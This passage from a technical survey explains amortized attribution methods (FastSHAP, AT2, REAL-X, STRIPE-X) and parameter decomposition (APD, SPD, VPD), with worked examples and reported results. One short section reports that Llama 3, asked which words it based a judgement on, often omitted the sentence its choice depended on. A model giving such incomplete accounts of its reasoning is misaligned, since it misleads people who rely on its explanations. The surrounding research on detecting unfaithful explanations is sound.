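where S is a random subset of the features, v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present, and φᵢ is the network's attribution for feature i. The average runs over inputs, classes and subsets. With d features, a subset of size k has a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. This favours very small and very large subsets. It excludes the empty and full subsets, so FastSHAP also requires completeness relative to v(∅). If the attributions miss the required total, a correction divides the gap equally among the features.

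The correction can change the attributions substantially. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), every random subset contains a single feature, which raises the output from 0 to 1. The loss alone is therefore minimized by attributing 1 to each feature. These attributions add up to 2 when the total should be 1, so the correction subtracts ½ from each and gives the Shapley values, (½, ½).

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP on datasets of news articles, census records and company bankruptcies. KernelSHAP solves the same least-squares problem separately for each input, and it needed about 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer network. During training, FastSHAP used 32 to 64 subsets per input and paired each subset with its complement, which makes the gradients less noisy.

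Most models can't run with features missing, so by default FastSHAP obtains v(S) from a separate surrogate network, trained to reproduce the explained model's output from randomly masked inputs. At its optimum, the surrogate gives the model's average output over all inputs that share the visible features. The main accuracy tests relied on the surrogate, so they measure how well the explainer predicts the surrogate's Shapley values, not how well the surrogate represents the original model. FastSHAP was also accurate with two other ways of removing features.

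### Learning from noisy attributions

A simpler approach is to calculate a rough estimate of each input's attributions and train the explainer on the estimates as if they were correct. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show why this works. Let a be the true attribution, g the explainer's prediction, and a + ε the estimate used as a label. If the estimate is unbiased, ε averages zero for every input. The expected squared error is then

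average of (g − a − ε)² = (g − a)² − 2(g − a) · (average of ε) + average of ε²

The middle term is zero. The last term is the variance of the label, which doesn't depend on g. The prediction that minimises the error against the noisy labels therefore also minimises the error against the true attributions.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂), a cheap estimate adds the features in one random order. Feature 1 gets an attribution of 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. The expected error of a prediction g is

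½(g − 1)² + ½g² = (g − ½)² + ¼

Every label is wrong by ½, but the loss is lowest at the correct value of ½.

Bias in the labels is more harmful than noise. If the labels average a + b, where a is the true attribution and b is the bias, the explainer's optimal output is a + b, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help. Covert and colleagues trained an explainer on labels from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, and it performed poorly. KernelSHAP is also somewhat biased, but its bias shrinks as the number of sampled subsets grows.

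The derivation assumes an average over many possible labels for each input, but in the experiments each training input had only one. A network that memorised its labels would reproduce their errors. A network's predictions are more accurate than its noisy training labels only if it effectively averages over similar inputs, which requires enough inputs. In a related task, predicting how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, Covert and colleagues found little benefit with 250 examples but a large benefit with 10,000.

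For photographs divided into 196 patches, the explainers were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although they were trained on labels computed with roughly a tenth as many samples. With the same total computation, training an explainer gave lower errors than running KernelSHAP separately on each image, for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. The explainers' accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's. LIME's attributions were harder to learn because their scale varies between inputs. Covert and colleagues caution that very noisy labels could make training fail, and that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the labels need.

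### Detecting poor predictions

An explainer with a low average error can still be badly wrong about some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a classifier labeled negative. The explainer highlighted "Better than" and missed "not amazing", which a much slower Shapley calculation identified as important.

They propose two ways to detect such failures. The first trains the explainer several times with different random seeds (20 in the experiments) and measures how much the attributions vary. The second trains another network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's attributions and a rough Monte Carlo estimate. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error on all inputs and on the most reliable half according to these measures.

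| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

Agreement between seeds can't reveal an error that all the explainers share. The second measure also picks up noise in the Monte Carlo estimates. As derived earlier, the expected squared difference from an unbiased estimate is the explainer's true error plus the variance of the estimate, so the measure could flag an accurate explanation because the estimate for that input is unusually noisy.

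For flagged inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues blend the two explanations:

λ · (explainer's attributions) + (1 − λ) · (Monte Carlo estimate)

They choose λ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Suppose the two explanations have unrelated errors, with mean squared errors of 0.3 and 0.1. The best λ is then 0.25, which lowers the mean squared error to 0.075. In the experiments, blending reduced the error even on datasets where the Monte Carlo estimates were worse than the explainer's predictions.

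These results measure closeness to Shapley values. The researchers also deleted the highest-scoring words and recorded the classifier's accuracy. On Yelp, they used blended explanations for 60% of the reviews and the explainer alone for the rest. When they deleted up to 30% of the words, the accuracy was close to that obtained with the slow Shapley calculation.

### Predicting ablation effects from attention

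Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a much smaller explainer for language models, which they call AT2. It estimates how much each source, such as a sentence in a document, influenced a generated answer. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens while the model generates the next one. AT2 gives source i the score

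Σ θₕ · attentionₕ(i)

where attentionₕ(i) is the total weight that head h gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The explainer has one coefficient θₕ per head, or 1,024 for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

AT2 trains its coefficients θ by removing random sets of sources and measuring how probable the original answer remains. It fits θ so that the total score of the remaining sources predicts this probability. For a new answer, it needs only the attention weights, which the language model has already calculated.

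Giving each head its own coefficient matters because many heads are poor guides to influence. Suppose one head gives two sources weights of 0.6 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging the heads gives both sources 0.35. If ablations show that only the first head tracks influence, coefficients of 1 and 0 rank the sources correctly. In a real example, a small language model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head gave high weights to the three field-goal distances that appeared in the answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report.

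Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run new ablations for every answer and is several times more efficient. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual ablation effects. Both measures resemble the training objective. In a more independent test, they used the scores to remove unimportant parts of the context before the model answered, which improved its answers on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA.

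Like other additive explanations, AT2 can't represent redundancy, such as two sentences that both contain the answer. But training AT2 can't lower the loss by changing the ablation effects, because they come from the language model.

### Selecting features

Selectors developed from methods that fit a separate mask to each input. The losses of these early methods contain terms with different purposes.

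| Method | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image mask | Class score after deletion | Finds a region that the classifier needs |
| | Area | Keeps the region small |
| | Total variation | Discourages scattered marks that disrupt the classifier |
| GNNExplainer | Prediction error on the masked graph | Keeps links that preserve the prediction |
| | Size | Limits the number of links |
| | Entropy | Pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 |

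GNNExplainer explains networks that process graphs. Its loss needs an entropy term because a continuous mask can keep every link at half strength, which leaves the reader unsure which links matter. The entropy of a mask value is 1 bit at 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and zero at 0 or 1.

Both methods run the original model on masked inputs. L2X, from 2018, and INVASE, from 2019, instead train a selector network together with a new predictor that sees only the selected features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the general objective, which training maximises, as the average of

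log q(y | selected features) − λ · R(selection)

where q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the answer y, and R increases with the number of selected features. The first term rewards informative features and the second rewards short explanations.

L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of k features. It makes k random draws from a smooth approximation to a discrete choice, so that gradients can pass through the selection. INVASE selects or omits each feature independently and penalises the number selected. It also subtracts the score of a network given the whole input, which makes the gradients less noisy but doesn't affect which selector is best.

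### Answers hidden in the selection

The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the answer and pass it to the predictor through its choice of features. This is called encoding. For example, a selector for photographs of cats and dogs could show the predictor one black background pixel on the left for every cat and one on the right for every dog. A predictor trained alongside it would learn that left means cat and right means dog. It would always be correct, even though the pixels show no part of the animal.

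This scores higher than a genuine explanation. If a selector shows 50 pixels around the animal's ears and the predictor assigns 95% probability to the right answer, the score is ln 0.95 − 50λ, or about −0.05 − 50λ. The encoding selector scores −λ, which is higher for any λ of zero or more. If cats and dogs are equally common, it could raise its average score to −λ/2 by showing nothing for cats and one pixel for dogs.

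Jethani and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector chooses at most one feature for each input. In a 28 × 28 image, the position of the chosen pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. When the input doesn't fully determine the answer, the selector can use different combinations of features to encode different probabilities.

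They also prove that the objective favours omitting features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, doctors test the blood for troponin to check for heart injury. A heart scan helps predict whether the patient will survive if the result is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can show the predictor the scan or the X-ray without the troponin result, because the choice of image already reveals that result.

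To test for encoding, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Each feature was visible with probability ½, independently of the input, so the choice of features carried no information about the label. They then gave EVAL-X the features that each selector had chosen for images of handwritten digits. The selectors included their own, REAL-X, and BASE-X, a jointly trained control that uses the same optimisation method.

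| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X achieved 96.0% accuracy while showing a single pixel. With the same pixels, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, with few or no pixels.

Score predictors are safer because their targets are measured separately. However, Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the weights of a linear model for each input could also encode the answer in those weights if the loss depends only on the prediction for that input. FastSHAP's loss makes this encoding much harder because the same attributions must predict the outputs for many subsets of the input features.

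### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X trains the predictor on random masks, as with EVAL-X, so that it can't learn the selector's code. The selector is still trained to maximise the predictor's accuracy, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. In the cat and dog example, a black pixel on the left would now lead to a prediction of about 50% for each animal, so the selector has to find pixels whose values help to identify the animal.

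Jethani and colleagues also tested REAL-X on artificial data in which one feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X selected that feature for every input, while the jointly trained selectors did so for only 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the method and dataset. However, REAL-X also selected irrelevant features more often. On one dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

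The digit results need some caution. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective, so a high EVAL-X score for REAL-X is partly expected. The selectors also showed different numbers of pixels, because the researchers chose the smallest selection that kept each selector's own accuracy within 5% of a model that saw the whole image. This choice favours encoding because a code needs few pixels.

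A test with chest X-rays provides more independent evidence. Two radiologists ranked four explanations for each of 50 images by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next-best method. But an explanation that helps a radiologist make a diagnosis may differ from the evidence a given model uses.

A selector trained on a dataset's labels explains the labels, not an existing model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) note in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that researchers often confuse the two kinds of explanation. To explain a model, the selector and predictor must train on the model's predictions.

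EVAL-X can also miss encoding. Hsia and colleagues constructed explanations for a film-review classifier without examining how it reached its predictions. From each review, they selected words that were much more common in training reviews with the predicted label than in others. EVAL-X achieved 83.7% accuracy with ten words and 92.4% with 100, close to the classifier's 92.5%. The words provided evidence about the label, but the classifier need not have relied on them.

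Puli and colleagues describe how this can mislead a reader. Suppose a reviewer writes that their day was terrible and the film was not great. A selector could detect the negative opinion in "not great" but show "terrible", because that word is more strongly associated with bad reviews. The predictor would be right, but the reader would see a word that describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

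### Measuring encoding

Puli and colleagues define a selector as encoding if, for some explanations it produces, the probability of the label given the values shown changes once we also know that the selector chose those features for this input. For example, a black pixel on the left leaves the probability of a cat at about ½, but knowing that the selector chose that pixel raises it to 1.

This definition also covers cases where the selected features are partly informative. Suppose a lender's decisions depend on three independent yes-or-no facts, each true for half of applicants: whether the applicant has a job, a high salary (from past or present work) and high savings. For applicants with jobs, a high salary leads to approval in 90% of cases and a low salary to refusal in 90%. For applicants without jobs, high and low savings have the same effects. A selector shows only salary for applicants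 with jobs and only savings for the others, so it never shows job status, which determines whether salary or savings matters.

An applicant with a job and a high salary has a 0.9 probability of approval. Among all applicants with a high salary, the probability is only ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7, because salary is irrelevant for half of them. The difference comes from information that the selector used but did not show.

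EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the label given only the values shown. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. But this guarantee may not hold if the selector can show only a limited number of features. They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information that the selection adds about the label)

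The added information is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose those features, given their values. It is zero if the explanation doesn't encode. The table gives the exact values for the lending example, with α = 20 as in their experiments.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | Added information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job status and the relevant fact | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
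| Relevant fact only | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always salary | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always job status | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The complete explanation scores highest on both measures. But if the selector can show only one fact, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation first and STRIPE-X ranks it last.

REAL-X had the same problem. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, with colours on the left and animals on the right. The colour determined whether the upper or lower animal set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the relevant animal and hid the colour, so its choice of patch encoded the colour. In a similar test with five numerical features, its selections matched this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs. Random masks prevent codes based purely on position, but a tight limit on the number of features can bring back such encoding.

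Puli and colleagues used the image data to compare STRIPE-X with EVAL-X and ROAR. ROAR is an older test that removes the selected features, retrains a model and checks how much information remains. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
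| Relevant animal only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch that best suggests the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Position indicates the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the complete one, because removing the relevant animal leaves nothing in the image that predicts the label, whether or not the explanation also showed the colour.

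STRIPE-X uses trained networks to estimate both of its terms. Puli and colleagues warn that estimation errors can give non-encoding explanations poor scores when α is large, or let encoding explanations pass when α is small. A high rank also doesn't mean that an explanation is useful. In the lending example, an applicant would probably learn more from the relevant fact alone than from her job status, yet STRIPE-X ranks her job status much higher.

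Language models can also encode when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. A second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or said to reverse them. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, the model gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence. Changing that sentence often changed the selected adjective, so the selection did depend on it.

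### Inputs the model never saw

Using the original model instead of a new predictor prevents the selector and predictor from learning to convey the prediction through the choice of mask. But the original model must then process masked inputs unlike anything in its training data, and training may have done little to determine its outputs on them.

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the two records always agree. Both are 1 for half of applicants and 0 for the rest. Model A outputs x₁, and model B outputs 10x₁ − 9x₂. They give the same output for every real applicant, so no test on the bank's data can distinguish them. For an applicant whose records are both 1, the effects of removing x₁ and x₂ one at a time depend on what replaces them.

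| Replacement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 0 | 10, −9 |
| Value from a random applicant | ½, 0 | 5, −4.5 |
| Value that agrees with the other record | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The large effects for model B are accurate, but they describe applicants who don't exist. A fidelity term that uses them rewards an explanation for matching behaviour that never affects a real decision. A mask optimised against the model can also exploit such behaviour, as the marks in Fong and Vedaldi's photographs did.

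Drawing a feature's replacement from the data can still combine values that never occur together if the draw ignores the remaining features. Jethani and colleagues criticize LIME and SHAP for this. Replacements that agree with the remaining features avoid the problem, but generating them requires a good model of the data. FastSHAP's surrogate learns the model's average output over such replacements directly.

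These realistic replacements also hide differences between models. With an ideal surrogate, both records would have a Shapley value of ¼ in both models, even though model A ignores x₂. Jethani and colleagues say their attributions reflect the information a feature provides, not its role in the model's calculation. Such attributions suit someone who wants to know which facts predict the bank's decisions, but an engineer who wants to know what would happen if one record were corrupted needs the effects in the first row.

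Retraining a model on masked inputs, as ROAR does, brings those inputs into its training distribution. But Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one the researcher wanted to explain. Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained model can also learn to decode an answer encoded in the pattern of masks.

Another remedy is to train the explained model to accept masks from the start. Hase and colleagues proposed adding randomly masked copies of every example to the training data, and Madsen and colleagues (2024) also train models to accept masks. The fidelity term can then use the explained model itself, without a surrogate. Like an attribution prior, this remedy requires changing the model. If the training masks are random, a selector may still produce patterns that were rare in training, such as an image with only one visible pixel.

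Ordinary masked text is easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues used a detector of such text to inflate fidelity scores on film reviews. It was right 91% to 94% of the time for the three attribution methods they tested, even though it also had to identify the predicted label of each masked input. After the explanation was removed, the classifier alone still gave its original answer an average probability of 77.7%. Adding the detector reduced this to 1.6%, which made the removed words seem essential.

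## Causal importance: replacing attribution by ablation inside the loss

Removing part of an input means replacing it with a baseline value, and the model may never have seen the result in training. Parameter decomposition instead removes parts of the network's weights. It writes the weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few components on any one input. Removing a component means multiplying it by zero, so there is no baseline to choose.

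For example, suppose a network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, and only one of x₁ and x₂ is non-zero at a time. Its weights (2, 3) can be split into the components (2, 0) and (0, 3), and each input needs only one of them. The weights can also be split into (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), but then every input needs both.

In a language model, one component can include weights from many neurons and layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They expect a single direction in the space of all weights to implement this fact. Ablating that direction should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

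### Choosing components by their gradients

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) has three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components, so it measures faithfulness to the weights rather than to the output.

The minimality loss tests whether a few components can reproduce the output. APD first estimates how much each component P matters on the current input. For a network with one output f, the estimate is

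|∇f · P|

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With several outputs, APD takes the root mean square of these values. It then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. In practice k is an average over a batch, as in BatchTopK. In some experiments, the researchers also penalised differences in hidden activations, because the chosen components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. End-to-end SAEs carry the same risk.

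The simplicity loss penalises complex components. Without it, a single component could contain the whole network and match its weights and output perfectly. The loss sums the p-th powers of the singular values of each active component's matrices, with p between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is its number of non-zero singular values, so this sum approximates rank in the same way that Lp approximates L0.

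Braun and colleagues derive the last two losses from description length. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and describing it takes α bits for each unit of rank, so an active component takes log₂ C + α × rank bits in total. If two components are nearly always active together, merging them saves the bits needed to name one of them. With α = 0, all components merge into one, and as α grows, each component approaches rank one.

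APD found the expected components, up to small errors, in toy networks where the researchers believed they knew the answer. One such network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. But APD often needed extensive tuning, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

APD's gradient-based attributions were another weakness. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but APD removes components entirely. In the function min(1, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), for example, if both weights and both inputs equal 1, the sum is 2. This is above the cap, so the gradient is zero for both weights. APD would have no basis for ranking them, yet removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients approximated ablation reasonably well but became unreliable where the network saturates, as an attention head can. They suggest replacing plain gradients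 with integrated gradients or learned masks.

The minimality loss also tests only one ablation per input, which removes every component outside the top k at once. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition that would pass this test without explaining the original network. It consists of one expert network per task, each unrelated to the original network's internals, plus a component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components add up to the original weights, and one expert is always enough to produce the output. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues define a component as inactive only if it can be ablated partly or fully, in any combination with other inactive components. Checking every combination took too much compute, so APD relied on the gradient attributions instead.

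### Learning what can be ablated

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) puts a sample of those combinations into the loss. SPD replaces attributions with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. If g is 0, ablating the component by any amount should not change the output. If g is 1, the component has to stay at full strength. If g is 0.7, it can be scaled down to 70% but no further.

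Small neural networks predict these importances, and SPD turns each one into a random mask,

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore falls somewhere between g and 1. SPD multiplies each component by its mask, adds up the results and runs the network with the new weights. One random draw per training step was sufficient. The full loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

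- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components
- the change in output when masks apply to every weight matrix at once
- the average change in output when masks apply to one matrix at a time, which is less noisy
- the importance penalty, Σ gᵖ

Without the importance penalty, SPD could set every importance to 1 and never ablate anything.

SPD also makes each component a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector, that belongs to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call these subcomponents, because it may take several to form a full component. Subcomponents take far less memory than APD's components and are simple enough that SPD needs no simplicity loss.

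Bushnaq and colleagues abandoned gradient attributions because gradients often approximate the effect of ablation poorly and attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks. If an attribution selects the wrong component, APD trains that component to produce the output, so a systematic error in the attributions becomes a systematic error in the decomposition. The top-k rule makes these errors harder to correct, since components outside the top k receive no gradient from the minimality loss. In SPD, gradients reach almost every subcomponent on every input.

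SPD did better than APD on toy networks. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD's subcomponents had 99% of the correct length on average, compared with about 90% for APD. APD's simplicity loss shrinks the weights, as an L1 penalty shrinks attributions, whereas SPD penalises only the importances. In a version of this network with an added rank-two identity matrix, SPD was allowed 20 subcomponents per matrix and used five for the features and two for the identity. APD failed on this version.

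On the network with 100 functions, APD split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found subcomponents that all worked together as one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a badly chosen k, but they had not been sure of the correct answer beforehand. This case therefore shows how much the loss can influence the result, even in a toy network.

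SPD has its own sensitive setting, the weight on Σ gᵖ. When it was too low, several subcomponents were important for the same feature. When it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and the outputs became inaccurate.

### Two weights that can replace each other

The capped function illustrates what these losses reward when parts of a network are redundant. The example is not an experiment from the papers, and it assumes that the two subcomponents are the weights w₁ and w₂. If the weights and inputs are all 1, the original output is 1 and the masked output is min(1, m₁ + m₂). Each mask value mᵢ can be as low as gᵢ, so the output stays at 1 under every allowed mask if g₁ + g₂ is at least 1.

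| Importances | Lowest possible output | Penalty, p = 0.4 | Penalty, p = 1 | Penalty, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) pass every ablation test, so the choice between them depends on the exponent. The penalty favours (1, 0) when p is below 1 and (0.5, 0.5) when p is above 1. Both are accurate, since the second weight is dispensable if the first stays at full strength, and both weights can also be halved at once. Removing only the first weight would also leave the output at 1, because the second weight is enough on its own, so (1, 0) shouldn't be read as showing that the output depends on the first weight. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that if a network can compensate for a missing part, that part may be causally important by their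 definition even though the output doesn't depend on it.

They also report that SPD works with p above 1, unlike the usual penalties for SAEs. With p = 2, an SAE could replace a latent of value 1 with two of value 0.5 and cut the penalty from 1 to 0.5. In SPD, splitting a weight that the network needs raises the penalty instead. The output becomes m₁/2 + m₂/2, which is correct only when both masks are 1, so both halves need an importance of 1 and the penalty doubles. This argument holds only for necessary parts. The illustration shows that p above 1 does spread importance across redundant ones.

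The importances (0.4, 0.4) are too low, but few random masks produce an error. The output falls below 1 only if the two values of r add up to less than ⅓, which has a 1 in 18 chance. Even then the drop is usually small, so the average squared error is only about 0.0004. The worst mask lowers the output to 0.8, giving a squared error of 0.04. With p = 2, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4) lowers the penalty by 0.18. The move therefore reduces the total loss once the penalty's weight exceeds about 0.002 under random masks, compared with 0.22 under the worst mask.

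### Letting an adversary choose the masks

The gap between average and worst masks was serious in language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that training on random masks alone left some permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks that a second optimiser chooses to maximise the KL divergence from the original output. This optimiser adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent but can't push any mask below g. To save computation, it carries these values over between batches and updates them three times per training step.

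The VPD loss is

0.5 · adversarial KL + 0.5 · random KL + 0.0002 · Σ gᵖ + 0.0001 · frequency penalty + 10⁷ · squared weight error

with the importance and frequency terms averaged over the tokens in a batch. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating too much on the worst cases. The coefficients differ so much partly because the terms have different scales. At the end of training, the squared weight error was only 0.0000024, yet after weighting it made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.6.

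VPD treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as a remainder with zero importance. The masks can keep or remove any amount of this remainder, so the loss penalises anything in it that affects the output.

The frequency penalty separates unrelated jobs. A single rank-one subcomponent might serve one purpose on some inputs and another purpose on others, and Σ gᵖ gives no reason to split it. For each subcomponent, the frequency penalty is therefore

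s · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the sum of its gᵖ over the batch. Suppose that a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 500 tokens, half of them for each job. Its penalty before averaging is about 4,484. Two subcomponents with 250 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 3,986, while Σ gᵖ is 500 either way.

Training starts with p at 2, because larger values are easier to optimise, and lowers it steadily to 0.4. In the illustration, the answer with the lowest loss would switch from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) when p fell below 1, five-eighths of the way through training. Since (0, 1) has the same loss as (1, 0), chance could determine which weight VPD labels important.

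| Aim | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the weights | Squared error | Squared error | Squared error, plus a removable remainder |
| Preserve the output | Keep only the top k | Random masks | Random and adversarial masks |
| Use few parts | Fixed average k | Σ gᵖ | Σ gᵖ |
| Keep parts simple | Penalty on singular values | Rank one | Rank one, plus frequency penalty |

A transformer predicts VPD's importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. It receives the model's activations for a whole passage, including later tokens, so it could encode the answer in its choice of subcomponents, much as a selector can encode a label in its choice of pixels. Bushnaq and colleagues say that near-perfect reconstruction would be trivial if they trained with the importances as masks. Random and adversarial masks make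 this kind of encoding much harder to use because they switch unselected subcomponents back on.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of the remaining subcomponents, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at any one token.

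The table shows the model's loss on text when it runs on different sets of subcomponents, without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
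| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore perform like a model that has had about an eighth of the training. This is a large loss, but other methods have the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they caution that the two models may not be comparable.

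#### Comparison with transcoders

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Each method replaced the model's four MLP layers, which process each token separately. With the usual training losses, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held under three ways of counting active parts. The counting method matters because a subcomponent covers only one of the two matrices in an MLP layer.

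But transcoders are usually trained on activations, while VPD is trained on the output. Training transcoders on the output too removed VPD's lead, but those transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained on. In the table, "clean" means each transcoder receives the original activations, and "altered" means it receives activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. The figures are increases in the model's loss, and those for matching conditions are the best results.

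| Method | Same conditions as in training | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing each layer's computation. They attribute VPD's stability partly to the many kinds of ablation in its training. Transcoders trained under a mixture of conditions might also be more stable, but these experiments didn't test that.

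#### Splitting and reproducibility

SAEs tend to split features when their dictionaries grow. VPD has less room to do this, because masks can turn unneeded subcomponents back on at any time. If it replaced one general subcomponent with many specialised ones, masks that turned on several of them together would make the layer's output too large. In four runs with half to four times the usual number of subcomponents, VPD always had between 6,500 and 7,000 that were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

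A second test measured the share of latents or subcomponents with more than one close match in a larger dictionary, which was 57.0% for one type of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. VPD's figure is harder to interpret because its subcomponents had low similarity across runs in general, which reduces multiple matches whether or not splitting occurs. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting.

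The low similarity between runs is a weakness. When only the random seed changed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its best match was 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on activations scored 0.61 to 0.81, and those trained on the output scored 0.35 to 0.44. As with SAEs, training on the output seems to make the parts less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set.

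#### Robustness to the adversary

Each evaluation started a new adversary, which chose one set of values for r and applied it to a whole batch of text. Longer searches did more damage.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, if p in the KL formula is the original model's distribution, a uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens has a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary had ruined the output by ablating only what VPD had labelled unimportant. The importances are reliable against random masks and short searches, but they don't meet their definition, which covers every combination of ablations.

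### Attribution graphs are not computations

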